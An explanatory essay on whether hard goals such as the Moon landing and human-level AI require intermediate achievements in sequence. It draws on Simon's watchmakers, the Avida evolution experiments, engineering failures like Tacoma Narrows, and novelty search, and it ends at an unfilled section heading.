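# Whether AI progress and other hard engineering goals require intermediate capabilities in sequence

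## What it means for one achievement to require another

Engineering projects often reach a hard goal by way of lesser ones, and historians and forecasters disagree about how many of those lesser achievements the goal required. The disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers expect machines to match people only after they gain certain intermediate capabilities, meaning abilities that fall short of the final goal. The Moon program raises a similar question. American astronauts learned to dock one spacecraft with another in orbit before any of them walked on the Moon, but did the landing require docking?

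The Apollo Moon landings required two spacecraft to meet in space, but only because of the route NASA chose. The main ship stayed in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down to the surface, and the lander then had to find the main ship again. NASA's *60 years ago*, an account of the agency's decision of July 1962, describes two other routes. One was to launch the ship in pieces and assemble it in Earth orbit, which also involved a meeting in space. The other, direct ascent, did not. It would have used one enormous rocket, landed a large stage of it on the Moon and flown that stage home. Direct ascent was a serious option. *Contending Modes*, from the agency's official history, reports that the working assumption at NASA in early 1961 was that it was probably the natural way to go. But it called for a rocket with nearly twice the thrust of the one Apollo eventually used, and most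 engineers thought that nobody could build it before the decade ended.

One achievement is a prerequisite of another if people could not have reached the later one without it by a given route. Docking was a prerequisite of the Moon landing in this limited sense. It was route-dependent, because one way to the Moon needed it and another did not. President Kennedy's deadline probably ruled out the way that didn't need docking, so "landing by 1970" has more prerequisites than "landing".

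### What AI developers build, and what they are aiming for

For AI, the same question is whether a system must be able to do some lesser thing before it can do everything a person can. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wants to see progress on learning continuously from experience, memory, reasoning and consistency, and considers all of them essential.

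Most of the systems in this debate are language models. Each is a neural network, a large web of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. In the first and largest phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in an immense collection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this phase takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model tries answers or actions, and the training procedure rewards good results. The reward may be based on human raters' preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly.

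Researchers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that allow different systems to be compared. By late 2025, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of undergraduate-level questions in subjects from chemistry to law. These scores are useful milestones, but a system that passes a law exam may still be unable to practise law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and practical usefulness. One cause is that test questions sometimes appear in a model's training data.

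"Human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) have no agreed definition. Hassabis, in Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, require a system that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* awards points for separate abilities such as visual processing and long-term memory. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, treats general intelligence as a continuum. Executives can use such terms even more loosely. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying in July 2026 that "We are, like, in the singularity now." Most of these usages share the idea of a system that can do practically all the intellectual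 work that people do.

The choice of definition can settle the question by accident. If AGI means a list of abilities that includes memory, then AGI requires memory by definition. It doesn't follow that developers must get memory working first, as a separate achievement, in order to get the other abilities, and that is the claim worth arguing over.

Forecasters care about prerequisites because human-level AI could not arrive before the last of them was met. If every step can be bypassed, slow progress on any one ability is weak evidence about the arrival date.

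### Four relations between an earlier and a later achievement

That A came before B is compatible with at least four relations between them, and more than one can hold at once.

In component dependence, the later achievement contains the earlier one as a working part. In *the universal tech tree*, an Asterisk article about his map of the history of technology, Étienne Fortier-Dubois points out that the Wright brothers drove the propellers of their first aeroplane with a chain drive from bicycles. An AI agent, which browses the web or edits files for a user, likewise contains a language model, with extra software around it.

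Knowledge dependence exists when building or running the earlier achievement reveals facts that people need for the later one. In *Gemini Paving the Way for Apollo*, Davis (2022) recalls that no one knew how to dock two spacecraft, so NASA used Project Gemini to find out before Apollo. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek ran its large model R1 on problems and used the written-out reasoning to train smaller models.

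In support dependence, one achievement provides the money, staff or permission needed for another. The Wrights' bicycle shop paid for their flying experiments, so the bicycle helped fund the aeroplane as well as supplying a part of it. Similarly, the popularity of chatbots has helped AI companies raise the money to develop leading systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

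Finally, in mere precedence, the earlier achievement came first because it was easier, and the later one did not need it. Electric cars were running by 1881, four years before the petrol car, but the petrol car could have been invented without them. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but the people who built ChatGPT 25 years later did not need a chess computer to do so.

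None of the other three relations is enough to make something a prerequisite. The Wrights' aeroplane contained a bicycle chain, but another kind of drive might have turned the propellers. Support is usually the easiest to replace, since a government or a rich patron can provide the same money as a shop. Knowledge may be harder to replace if only a real flight or a full-sized training run can reveal it, and much of the case for stages relies on such examples.

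Distillation, the method DeepSeek used to train its smaller models, shows that what an achievement requires can depend on how it is reached. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the teacher has to exist first. The teacher's developers had no such model to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation can spread advanced capabilities but cannot directly push the frontier forward. Distillation therefore requires a strong earlier model, but this does not show that the ability itself requires one.

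### Three claims about stages

People who say that a hard goal "requires stages" may have any of these claims in mind:

- *The some-steps claim*: nobody can go straight from the present position to the goal, so some intermediate achievement or other must come first.
- *The named-steps claim*: a particular achievement, such as orbital docking or continual learning, must come first.
- *The fixed-order claim*: the necessary achievements must come in one sequence.

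The fixed-order claim is the strongest and the some-steps claim is the weakest. People often use evidence for the weakest claim to argue for a stronger one. A small dependency graph, with arrows from each achievement to those it makes possible, shows how the claims differ.

```
A ──┐
    ├── both together ──► C
B ──┘                     ▲
                          │
D ──── on its own ────────┘
```

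Suppose a team can reach goal C either with A and B together or with D alone. The some-steps claim is true, because a team with none of A, B and D cannot reach C. The named-steps claim is false for all three, because a team can take either route and skip the other. The fixed-order claim is also false, since A-B-C, B-A-C and D-C are all possible. If D were not an option, A and B would both be required, but a team could still do them in either order. The fixed-order claim would become true if B also required A.

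Mathematicians have worked out this structure in detail for school subjects. *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces* (Doignon and Falmagne, 2015) represents a student's knowledge as the set of problem types the student has mastered, and then lists which sets can occur. One example covers ten skills from beginning algebra. A student who can graph a line from its equation has always mastered four simpler skills, including plotting a point and adding integers. The student can also either graph integer functions, or both multiply two binomials and simplify quotients with exponents. This is the graph above, with graphing integer functions in place of D.

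The dependencies in Doignon and Falmagne's example tightly restrict the order of skills but do not fix it. The example allows 34 combinations of its ten skills. With no dependencies, ten skills would allow 1,024 combinations, and in a single fixed order they would allow 11 (none, the first, the first two and so on).

A single list of prerequisites cannot describe an achievement that can be reached in more than one way. *Learning Sequences* (2008) identifies this problem in ALEKS, a teaching program that applies the theory. The program represented each concept as having one set of prerequisites, although students can reach some concepts by several pathways. A list of "things AI still needs" has the same limitation if it leaves out the alternatives.

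### Telling a prerequisite from mere precedence

The direct test of whether one achievement requires another is to remove or skip the earlier one and see whether the later one still happens. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly applies the same standard to claims about the order of inventions. He says convincing proof would require running history more than once, which is impossible.

The order in which inventions appeared is poor evidence that one required another, and doesn't even reliably show which was harder. Fortier-Dubois found that the earliest evidence for the hourglass dates from 1338, a few decades after the mechanical clock, although people had been blowing glass for well over a thousand years. His map of inventions now has more than 1,550 technologies and 1,700 connections, but he drew a connection wherever he found one invention described as an improvement, application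 or consequence of another. The connections show how inventions descended from earlier ones, but don't establish whether they could have arrived some other way.

Data on which abilities occur together have a similar weakness. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (2023) infers dependencies between job skills by comparing two conditional probabilities. Occupations that need programming also need mathematics more often than the reverse, so the method draws an arrow from mathematics to programming. But

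p(maths | programming) = p(both) / p(programming), and
p(programming | maths) = p(both) / p(maths),

so the comparison always favours an arrow from the commoner skill to the rarer one. Take 100 occupations, of which 60 need mathematics and 20 need programming. If the two skills had nothing to do with each other, about 12 occupations would need both by chance. The probabilities would then be 60% and 20%, and the arrow would appear anyway unless some further check screened it out. Mathematics may well be a prerequisite of programming, but this comparison alone cannot establish it.

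The algebra example needs the same caution, since multiplying binomials doesn't seem to help with drawing a line. More likely, students who can multiply binomials have gone far enough in the course to pick up whatever drawing a line requires. Doignon and Falmagne report that students succeed about 93% of the time when they try a skill that the model marks as within reach. That is good evidence that the preparation is sufficient. To learn whether it is necessary, we would need to know how often students succeed without it.

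Researchers who classify the abilities of language models face the same problem. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) sort abilities into layers by whether people develop one before another and whether one supplies operations on which the other builds. They caution that finding two abilities in the same task is not enough to show that one depends on the other, and that their way of constructing the layers does not validate the dependencies. They also describe "ability inversion", in which a model does well on advanced reasoning tests but poorly at counting. Taken at face value, this is a natural removal test, and it is evidence against counting being a prerequisite for advanced reasoning in machines. However, because of the evaluation gap, a high score may not mean that the model has the advanced ability.

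Some dependencies are also a matter of degree. *CurLL* (2025), a framework for testing how language models learn over time, rates links between childhood skills on a five-point scale. The top grade marks an essential foundation, while the middle grade covers a skill that "often occurs first, but not strictly necessary". The scale is useful, but the ratings come from a language model told to act as an expert in child development, and no one checked them by removing a skill. A removal test can also have graded results. Without docking, for example, a Moon landing might still have happened, but later and at greater cost.

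If anyone reaches the goal without the step, the goal did not require it. A failure without the step is weaker evidence that the step was required, because the attempt may have lacked money or skill, or nobody may have tried the alternative for long enough. Independent inventions help only a little. Kelly cites a list of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, which is good evidence that inventing the bulb did not require Edison. But those inventors shared much of their science, so the list cannot show which parts of it they could have done without.

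Researchers can train a neural network from scratch without the material that teaches one skill and see whether another skill still develops. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes artificial training tasks that separate looking up one fact in a given text, recalling one fact from training, and reasoning across two facts. Because the experimenters control which skill depends on which, they can check whether their estimates of dependence predict the order in which the network learns the skills.

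## The case that hard goals must be reached in stages

There are three main reasons to think that people need lesser achievements on the way to a hard goal. They lose less unfinished work if it consists of parts that hold together on their own. They find a solution sooner if they can tell they are getting closer. And they can discover some facts only by building something. The classic arguments about stable parts and signals of progress come from models of evolution and random invention, so they may not apply to engineers, who can plan.

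### Parts that hold together

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, compared two imaginary watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had about 1,000 parts each. Customers phoned them often. Tempus built each watch in one long sequence, and an unfinished watch fell apart whenever he put it down to answer the phone. Hora built stable subassemblies of ten parts, joined ten of those into a larger unit, and joined ten larger units into a watch. When he was interrupted, he lost only the subassembly he was working on.

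Simon supposed that the chance of an interruption was p = 0.01 for each part added. Let q = 1 − p = 0.99 be the chance that a placement succeeds, and let E(n) be the average number of placements, including wasted ones, that it takes to assemble n parts in a row. A watchmaker must first assemble n − 1 parts, which takes E(n − 1) placements on average, and then add one more. With probability p the phone rings during that last placement and he has to start again, so

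E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + p E(n), or E(n) = [E(n − 1) + 1] / q.

Starting from E(0) = 0, this adds up to

E(n) = 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/qⁿ = (1 − qⁿ) / (p qⁿ).

For Tempus, n is 1,000. His chance of getting through a whole watch without a call is about 43 in a million, and the formula gives about 2.3 million placements per watch. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten. These are 100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself. Each assembly takes about 10.6 placements, or about 1,170 in all. Tempus therefore does about 2,000 times as much work per watch as Hora.

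Simon's own figure was "about four thousand". He reached it by assuming that Tempus loses 100 parts' worth of work per attempt and Hora loses five. Five is roughly right for Hora's interrupted attempts, but nine in ten of his attempts finish and use all ten parts, so his average attempt takes about 9.6 placements. Correcting this roughly halves the ratio, and the rest of the difference is rounding. Simon warned readers not to take the number seriously, and thought his assumptions probably understated the advantage of stable parts in evolution.

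The two methods differ most in how the work grows with the size of the watch. For a watch of 2,000 parts, Tempus would need about 54 billion placements, while Hora would need only about twice as many as before. The gap also depends on how often the phone rings. For the original watch, if p were 0.001 instead of 0.01, Tempus would need only about 1.5 times as many placements as Hora. If nobody called, Tempus would be slightly faster, because Hora needs 110 extra placements to join the subassemblies.

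Hora's choice of subassemblies also matters little. If he made 40 subassemblies of 25 parts each and joined them all in one final assembly, he would need about 1,190 placements, almost the same as before. The model supports the claim that some stable stages are necessary when interruptions are common, but not the claim that any particular stage is necessary.

This may apply only partly to engineering. An interruption doesn't usually destroy an engineer's unfinished work, since the drawings and computer code remain. But large projects do lose work when funding stops or staff leave, and a result that is already useful may survive where a half-finished one would not.

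A more common problem is an error that nobody can find. Simon's example of a safe is closer to this. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar guessing blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. Engineers gain a similar advantage by testing the parts of a machine separately, because each test shows whether that part works. This is a strong reason to divide a project into parts that can work or fail on their own. It is a much weaker reason to expect a series of lesser achievements in the outside world, because a team can test its parts in a workshop and then attempt the final goal directly.

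### Rewards for partial success

If a safe's dials don't click, a burglar can't tell when nine of the ten are right. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes an evolution experiment that removed such signals of partial progress. The experiment used Avida, a software system in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. A program gained extra time if it could perform any of nine logic functions on strings of 0s and 1s.

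The hardest function was EQU ("equals"), which outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs' only logic instruction was NAND, which outputs a 0 only if both inputs are 1. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus instructions that move the intermediate results. Performing EQU multiplied the processing time a program received by 32, while the two simplest functions doubled it. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs that could only copy themselves.

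| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU produced about 21 million genetic sequences each on average, against about 12 million in the populations with every reward, so a lack of attempts doesn't explain their failure. Chance alone is also very unlikely to explain the gap between 23 successes and zero. Zero out of 50 doesn't prove that EQU was impossible without simpler rewards, however, since a true success rate of 5% would still produce 50 failures about one time in 13.

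The middle row is close to the removal test described earlier. It covers 36 reward schemes, each leaving out one or two of the simpler functions, with ten populations per scheme. EQU evolved at least once under every scheme. So the populations needed rewards for some simpler functions, but no particular function or pair of functions had to be rewarded. The drop from 46% to 34% may mean that the missing rewards helped, though Lenski and colleagues could not rule out chance.

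These runs have two limitations as a removal test. Programs could still perform a function after its reward was withdrawn, so they could still have gained that ability on the way to EQU. The researchers also went from withdrawing two rewards to withdrawing all eight, which leaves open how few would have been enough.

In one population, EQU depended heavily on earlier functions, but the path to it was irregular. The first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its instructions for that function, and 22 of those also served simpler functions, which is component dependence. Yet the mutation just before EQU appeared had destroyed the program's ability to perform the NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program could no longer perform EQU, so this lineage had to lose an earlier ability to gain the later one.

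Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, point out that EQU could evolve because the table of rewards provided useful steps towards it. They add that the programs mutated at a much higher rate than most living things, which made lucky pairs of mutations more common. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck", and replied that evolutionary theory requires simpler functions to be useful. That is a good answer for biologists, but it means that the experiment assumed a goal with useful simpler versions, and some hard goals may not have any.

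The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak ran a similar experiment on invention, described in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004). Their program began with a single NAND circuit and, at each step, randomly wired together up to 12 existing circuits. It also had a list of "needs", such as adding binary numbers of a given length. If a new circuit came closer to meeting a need than any existing circuit, the program kept it as a building block for later ones.

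Given a list of needs chosen to lead towards addition, the program found an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two 8-digit binary numbers, within 64,000 steps. It would have had practically no chance of finding this circuit directly, because there are more than 10 to the power 177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs, and only one of them is correct addition.

Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder from the list of needs. A full adder adds three binary digits and is the usual building block for longer sums. Without it, the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. In Avida, by contrast, populations could still evolve EQU without the reward for any one simpler function. This is probably because several combinations of logic functions could lead to EQU, while the list for adders had little else between simple logic and 2-bit addition.

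Even so, the program occasionally found the 2-bit adder before the full adder when the full adder was on its list of needs. It had kept circuits that came close to being full adders, and those were useful enough. The full adder had to be on the list, but the program did not have to complete one first. A forecaster who treated the full adder as a required milestone would have been wrong in those runs.

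The order of invention also varied. Some runs produced the logic function "implies" before the simpler "not". Arthur adds in *An Experiment in Evolution* that long periods with little progress ended when a key circuit appeared and quickly made several others possible. For example, a full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, and 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders would follow soon after.

The stages also had to be related to the goal. When Arthur and Polak replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, the program did worse. When they made the final goals random, the usual intermediate needs often failed to lead to them. Intermediate needs worked best for goals like addition, in which a complicated circuit repeats simpler ones in a regular pattern.

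Arthur suggests that radar, similarly, might not have developed without radio and the demand for radio communication. His model with Polak is weak evidence for this, because they wrote its list of needs in advance. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) presents a more realistic model, in which a society's needs and technologies develop together. But it still leaves out the engineer who wants radar and develops the necessary parts for that purpose.

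### Search and design

Lenski and colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program themselves that performed EQU, the function that 50 populations had not evolved, although the program could not copy itself. They did not need to be rewarded for simpler functions first because they understood logic and knew what the program had to do.

Someone who understands binary arithmetic can design an 8-bit adder by connecting eight full adders in a row. The finished circuit still contains full adders, but the designer can work out the parts and the whole together. Arthur and Polak accept that inventors rarely combine things at random, but reply that all new technologies are still combinations of existing components. This is a good argument that technologies depend on their components, but it doesn't show that each component had to be a separate achievement with a use of its own.

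Designers can work on a part that has no immediate use because they know what it is for. Evolution has no foresight, so an intermediate form has to be useful when it appears, or at least lucky enough to survive. Simon noted that people can also start from whatever worked on a similar problem, and that this can greatly reduce the search for a solution or remove the need for it.

These advantages depend on how well the designers understand their subject. Logic circuits are an extreme case, because the rules are known exactly and anyone can check a design on paper. In most engineering, designers still have to try things. Magee and Frey (2006) observed more than 300 students over seven repetitions of a design exercise, and argue that rules of thumb are especially helpful for planning a sequence of experiments and revising the design based on the results. The students' methods were economical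 and highly effective, although they departed from the theoretical optimum. People who design this way still need some trials, though far fewer than a blind search does.

Training an AI system is somewhere between search and design, because engineers design the network and the training procedure but do not write the abilities in by hand. In reinforcement learning, a model that is rewarded only for complete success and never succeeds has nothing to learn from, much like the populations rewarded only for EQU. Theorists have also proved that neural networks learn certain functions step by step. So the Avida result may apply more to how a model learns during training than to the order in which researchers must make discoveries.

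### Facts that only building reveals

The argument about knowledge is harder for a clever designer to escape, because it concerns things that designers don't know to think about. Two engineers who became historians of engineering have made versions of it. In *What Engineers Know*, an interview in Invention & Technology, Walter Vincenti says that to get brand-new knowledge "you simply have to try things". He describes this with the psychologist Donald Campbell's phrase "blind variation and selective retention", where "blind" means that engineers cannot foresee the outcome of a trial, not that they choose what to try at random. In *Success Through Failure*, Henry Petroski (2013) argues that a failure can reveal weaknesses in a design that years of success would have hidden.

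Their views suggest an argument with four premises:

1. A design that goes well beyond existing practice will sometimes behave in ways that its designers did not consider.
2. Calculations and simulations include only the effects that somebody has put into them, so designers cannot count on them to reveal this behaviour.
3. Building and using something less ambitious will often reveal it at a cost that the project can bear.
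4. Discovering it for the first time in the final version may cost lives or end the project.

If all four are true, people who want to reach a very ambitious goal safely should expect to build less ambitious things first.

London's Millennium Bridge illustrates the first two premises. Apart from an unusually shallow profile, the footbridge's design should have been close to routine. The designers allowed for the downward force of footsteps but assumed that walkers did not also push sideways, which they do slightly. When the bridge opened in 2000, it swayed sideways so much that it had to close three days later. Petroski, writing for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC, 2006), concludes that more refined computer models will not end failures of this sort. A simulation could have included the sideways force only if somebody had realised that it mattered.

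The case also counts against the third premise. Footbridges are the oldest kind of bridge, yet designers had not learned from earlier ones to allow for this problem. Lesser achievements reveal a weakness only if they come close enough to the conditions in which it appears.

Vincenti's own career provides another example. In the late 1950s, his department at Stanford worked on a wind tunnel meant to reproduce the conditions around a spacecraft returning to Earth. A powerful spark heated gas in a small chamber, and the gas shot out through a nozzle at very high speed. The design looked promising, but the spark also knocked material off the chamber walls, which contaminated the airstream. Nobody found a way to fix this, and interest in the design faded.

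His main historical case is the Britannia Bridge, which carried a railway across the Menai Strait in Wales. In the 1840s Robert Stephenson proposed an entirely new design, with trains running through two huge tubes of wrought-iron plate. He and his colleagues tested the design and found that the top of a tube tended to buckle under compression, a problem that nobody had studied. Engineers later applied the findings to cranes, ships' hulls and eventually aeroplanes, although they built only a few more bridges of this type. This is knowledge dependence without component dependence, because the later work used the findings but no part of the bridge.

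However, Stephenson's team learned about buckling from tests, without first building a series of smaller tubular railway bridges. The example shows that they needed experiments. It shows that they needed a lesser achievement only if a test beam counts as one, and most people who talk about stages mean something more substantial. The case for full stages is stronger when a test cannot reproduce the conditions of use, such as a crowd walking across a bridge.

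Better theory does not usually remove the need for experiments. Vincenti says that it is hard to find cases in which the theory was well worked out before the practice. Thermodynamics, for instance, developed from attempts to explain steam engines that people had already built. Engineers also usually have to test a theory before they can safely rely on its calculations instead of experiments. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes how researchers use experiments to judge how well a theory will work in design.

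Later engineers may be able to skip many trials, though, because they can look up or simulate what an earlier team could learn only by building. With computers, airflow calculations that took weeks or months on desk calculators early in Vincenti's career now take seconds. Some people expect very intelligent AI systems to replace most experiments with reasoning, but premise 2 would apply to their simulations as well.

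Some of what engineers learn by building is tacit skill, know-how that they can use but cannot fully write down. A newcomer can't get this from a textbook or a simulation, but a new project can get it by hiring people who have worked on an earlier one.

### Learning from other people's stages

A team may also be able to learn from other people's attempts at lesser achievements. By the mid-nineteenth century, wind had destroyed many suspension bridges, and British engineers thought them unsuitable for railways. John Roebling, an American engineer, studied the failures. As Petroski tells it, Roebling worked out that a bridge needed a heavy deck, a stiff framework and extra cables to steady it. His railway suspension bridge across the Niagara Gorge opened in 1854 and survived the winds.

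Somebody had to build a series of bad bridges before Roebling could design his, but he could learn from them without building them himself. The knowledge he needed also depended on his choice of design. Stephenson had solved a similar problem with a tube, for which he needed to know about buckling instead.

Roebling's successors show that people can also learn the wrong lesson from a series of successes. After his design for the Brooklyn Bridge had proved itself, other engineers gradually left out the steadying cables and then the stiff framework, and finally reduced the weight. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 succeeded with a main span of 3,500 feet, nearly double the previous record. It had no stiffening framework, but its deck and cables were so heavy that the wind could not move them much. Later designers copied its slender look on narrower, lighter bridges. One of these, the Tacoma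 Narrows Bridge, followed a long line of successes, but it twisted apart in the wind in 1940, four months after opening.

Petroski sees this as part of a broader pattern. Discover's *the man who predicted the bridge collapse kind of* lists major bridge collapses at the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and the West Gate in 1970. Two British engineers, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, pointed out in 1977 that the gaps were all about 30 years. One suggested explanation is that each generation of engineers forgets what the last one learned. Five selected disasters are too few to establish a cycle. The cause Sibly studied is more convincing than the timing. According to American Scientist, he was looking at failures that came from stretching existing methods to fit new situations.

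Before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed, engineers had a warning from less extreme designs. The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge in New York and the Deer Isle Bridge in Maine opened in 1939, and their decks moved in the wind. Engineers disagreed about what caused the movement and how to correct it, and apparently none feared that a bridge was about to collapse.

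## The case that stages can be skipped or cannot be named in advance

Critics of the argument for stages hold three different views, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the other two. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, computer scientists who study artificial evolution, accept that there are steps on the way to hard goals but think people usually can't recognise them beforehand. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus warned that an early success may not be a step towards the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, think a single insight could take AI from unimpressive to superhuman with little in between.

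### Steps that people cannot recognise beforehand

A program that searches for a solution needs a rule for which candidates to keep, and the obvious rule is to keep those closest to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that this rule can lead a search away from the steps it needs. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together, which seems to take you further from getting free.

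Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search that rewards progress towards the goal is unlikely to reach it in a reasonable time. Such a search often gets stuck at a local optimum, a candidate that scores better than all its near variations but isn't a solution. In the Avida experiment, the populations rewarded only for EQU had no signal of partial progress to follow, whereas a deceptive problem provides one that leads the search away from the goal.

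Researchers often respond by setting a series of graded tasks, each a little harder than the last. Lehman and Stanley object that somebody has to know the right steps in order to set the tasks, and that this may be impossible for an ambitious goal. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. It works as follows:

1. The researchers decide what counts as behaviour. For a robot in a maze, they used the place where it stopped.
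2. The program tries out a candidate and compares its behaviour with that of the current population and of an archive of past candidates that were unusual in their time.
3. The candidate's novelty score, ρ, is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μₖ:

   ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

4. The candidates with the highest scores reproduce, with random changes. Any candidate above a set score joins the archive.
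5. The program also checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but only in order to stop the search.

Suppose k is 3 and distances are squared, as they were in the maze. One robot stops in a crowded dead end, where its nearest neighbours are 1, 1 and 2 units away. Its score is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. Another stops in an empty corridor, where its nearest neighbours are 10, 11 and 12 units away, and scores about 122. The second robot is far more likely to reproduce, even if the first stopped much closer to the exit.

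Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots, each controlled by a small neural network. The robots could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. In the hard maze, dead ends ran towards the goal, so a robot had to move away from the goal to reach it. They compared novelty search with a search that rewarded closeness to the goal and with one that chose parents at random.

| Maze | Runs solved by rewarding closeness | Runs solved by novelty search | Runs solved by random selection |
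| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than choosing at random. Even in the medium maze, it took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search.

The second experiment is more informative, because a maze built to mislead favours this theory. Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres when distance was rewarded. The best robots walked 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. More than 40% of the runs that rewarded distance settled on robots that took fewer than four steps. A robot that falls a long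 way forward scores well early on, but falling further doesn't lead to walking. The advantage of novelty search was much smaller here than in the hard maze.

The last row of the table shows a limit of novelty search, since the difference between five and two successes in 100 could easily be chance. With two outer walls gone, a robot could wander off into empty space and keep finding new places to stop without learning anything about the maze. Success depended on whether being different required a robot to learn something useful, rather than on the number of possible behaviours. Novelty search still worked in the enclosed maze when the researchers increased that number by recording each robot's position 200 times instead of once.

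Novelty search also depends on what it compares. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places could look the same. So the method works without a list of steps, but someone still has to know which differences matter. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" than pursuing a goal. They expect it to fail where the possibilities are too vast, and suggest using ordinary rewards to refine a rough solution once it has found one.

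The deceptive maze is still used as a test. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls it a representative benchmark, and its experiments also compare robots by where they stop. It is hard to know how far such results apply to human research. Nature rules out many ideas, much as a maze's walls rule out many paths, but researchers can also spend years producing novel results that don't help with a given goal.

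The novelty search results count against the assumption that people can find the intermediate steps by looking for what already resembles the goal. They do not show that stages can be skipped. The networks began small and gained connections over time, so simple behaviours generally came before complex ones, and a successful robot usually had less capable ancestors.

The maze experiments also don't show that naming the steps is always impossible. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that the maze stands for problems in which the exact steps are unknown. Anyone with a map of the maze could mark points along the correct route and reward robots for reaching them. Whether people can name the steps to a goal therefore depends on how much they already know about the route. NASA could say in 1962 that its chosen route to the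 Moon needed docking, because engineers understood orbits well enough to plan the trip. Lehman and Stanley argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* that measures of progress become less informative as goals become more ambitious. If they are right, a list of the abilities AI still lacks should be least reliable when human-level AI is furthest away.

### The pictures that nobody planned

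Stanley and Lehman's book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) extends the argument to human achievement. Much of their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose a favourite from a set of images, the program produced variations on it, and the visitor chose again. Other visitors could continue from any published picture. Stanley bred a picture of a car from somebody else's picture of an alien face. The alien's eyes became the wheels, but someone who set out to make a car would have had no reason to start with a face.

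Another visitor's picture looked like a skull, although the images that led to it did not. When researchers ran an automatic search that rewarded resemblance to the finished skull, the results were still poor after 30,000 generations. Stanley's explanation is that resemblance was the wrong measure of progress. The visitors had kept the earlier pictures because they found them interesting for other reasons.

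The comparison is not quite fair, because the automatic search had to reproduce one particular picture, while the visitors could have ended up with a butterfly or a teapot and been just as pleased. Their success shows that people who follow their interests will find something good, but not that they would find a skull if they needed one. People who want human-level AI are more like the automatic search, though they would accept many different designs.

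The book's historical examples have a similar weakness. Vacuum tubes, whose inventors were not trying to build a computer, are a good example of a step that people could recognise only afterwards. But the engineers who built the first electronic computers did have that goal, and they deliberately chose tubes for it. Unplanned work may supply the parts of an invention that is still decades away, while planning is more useful once most of the parts exist.

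### Early successes that lead nowhere

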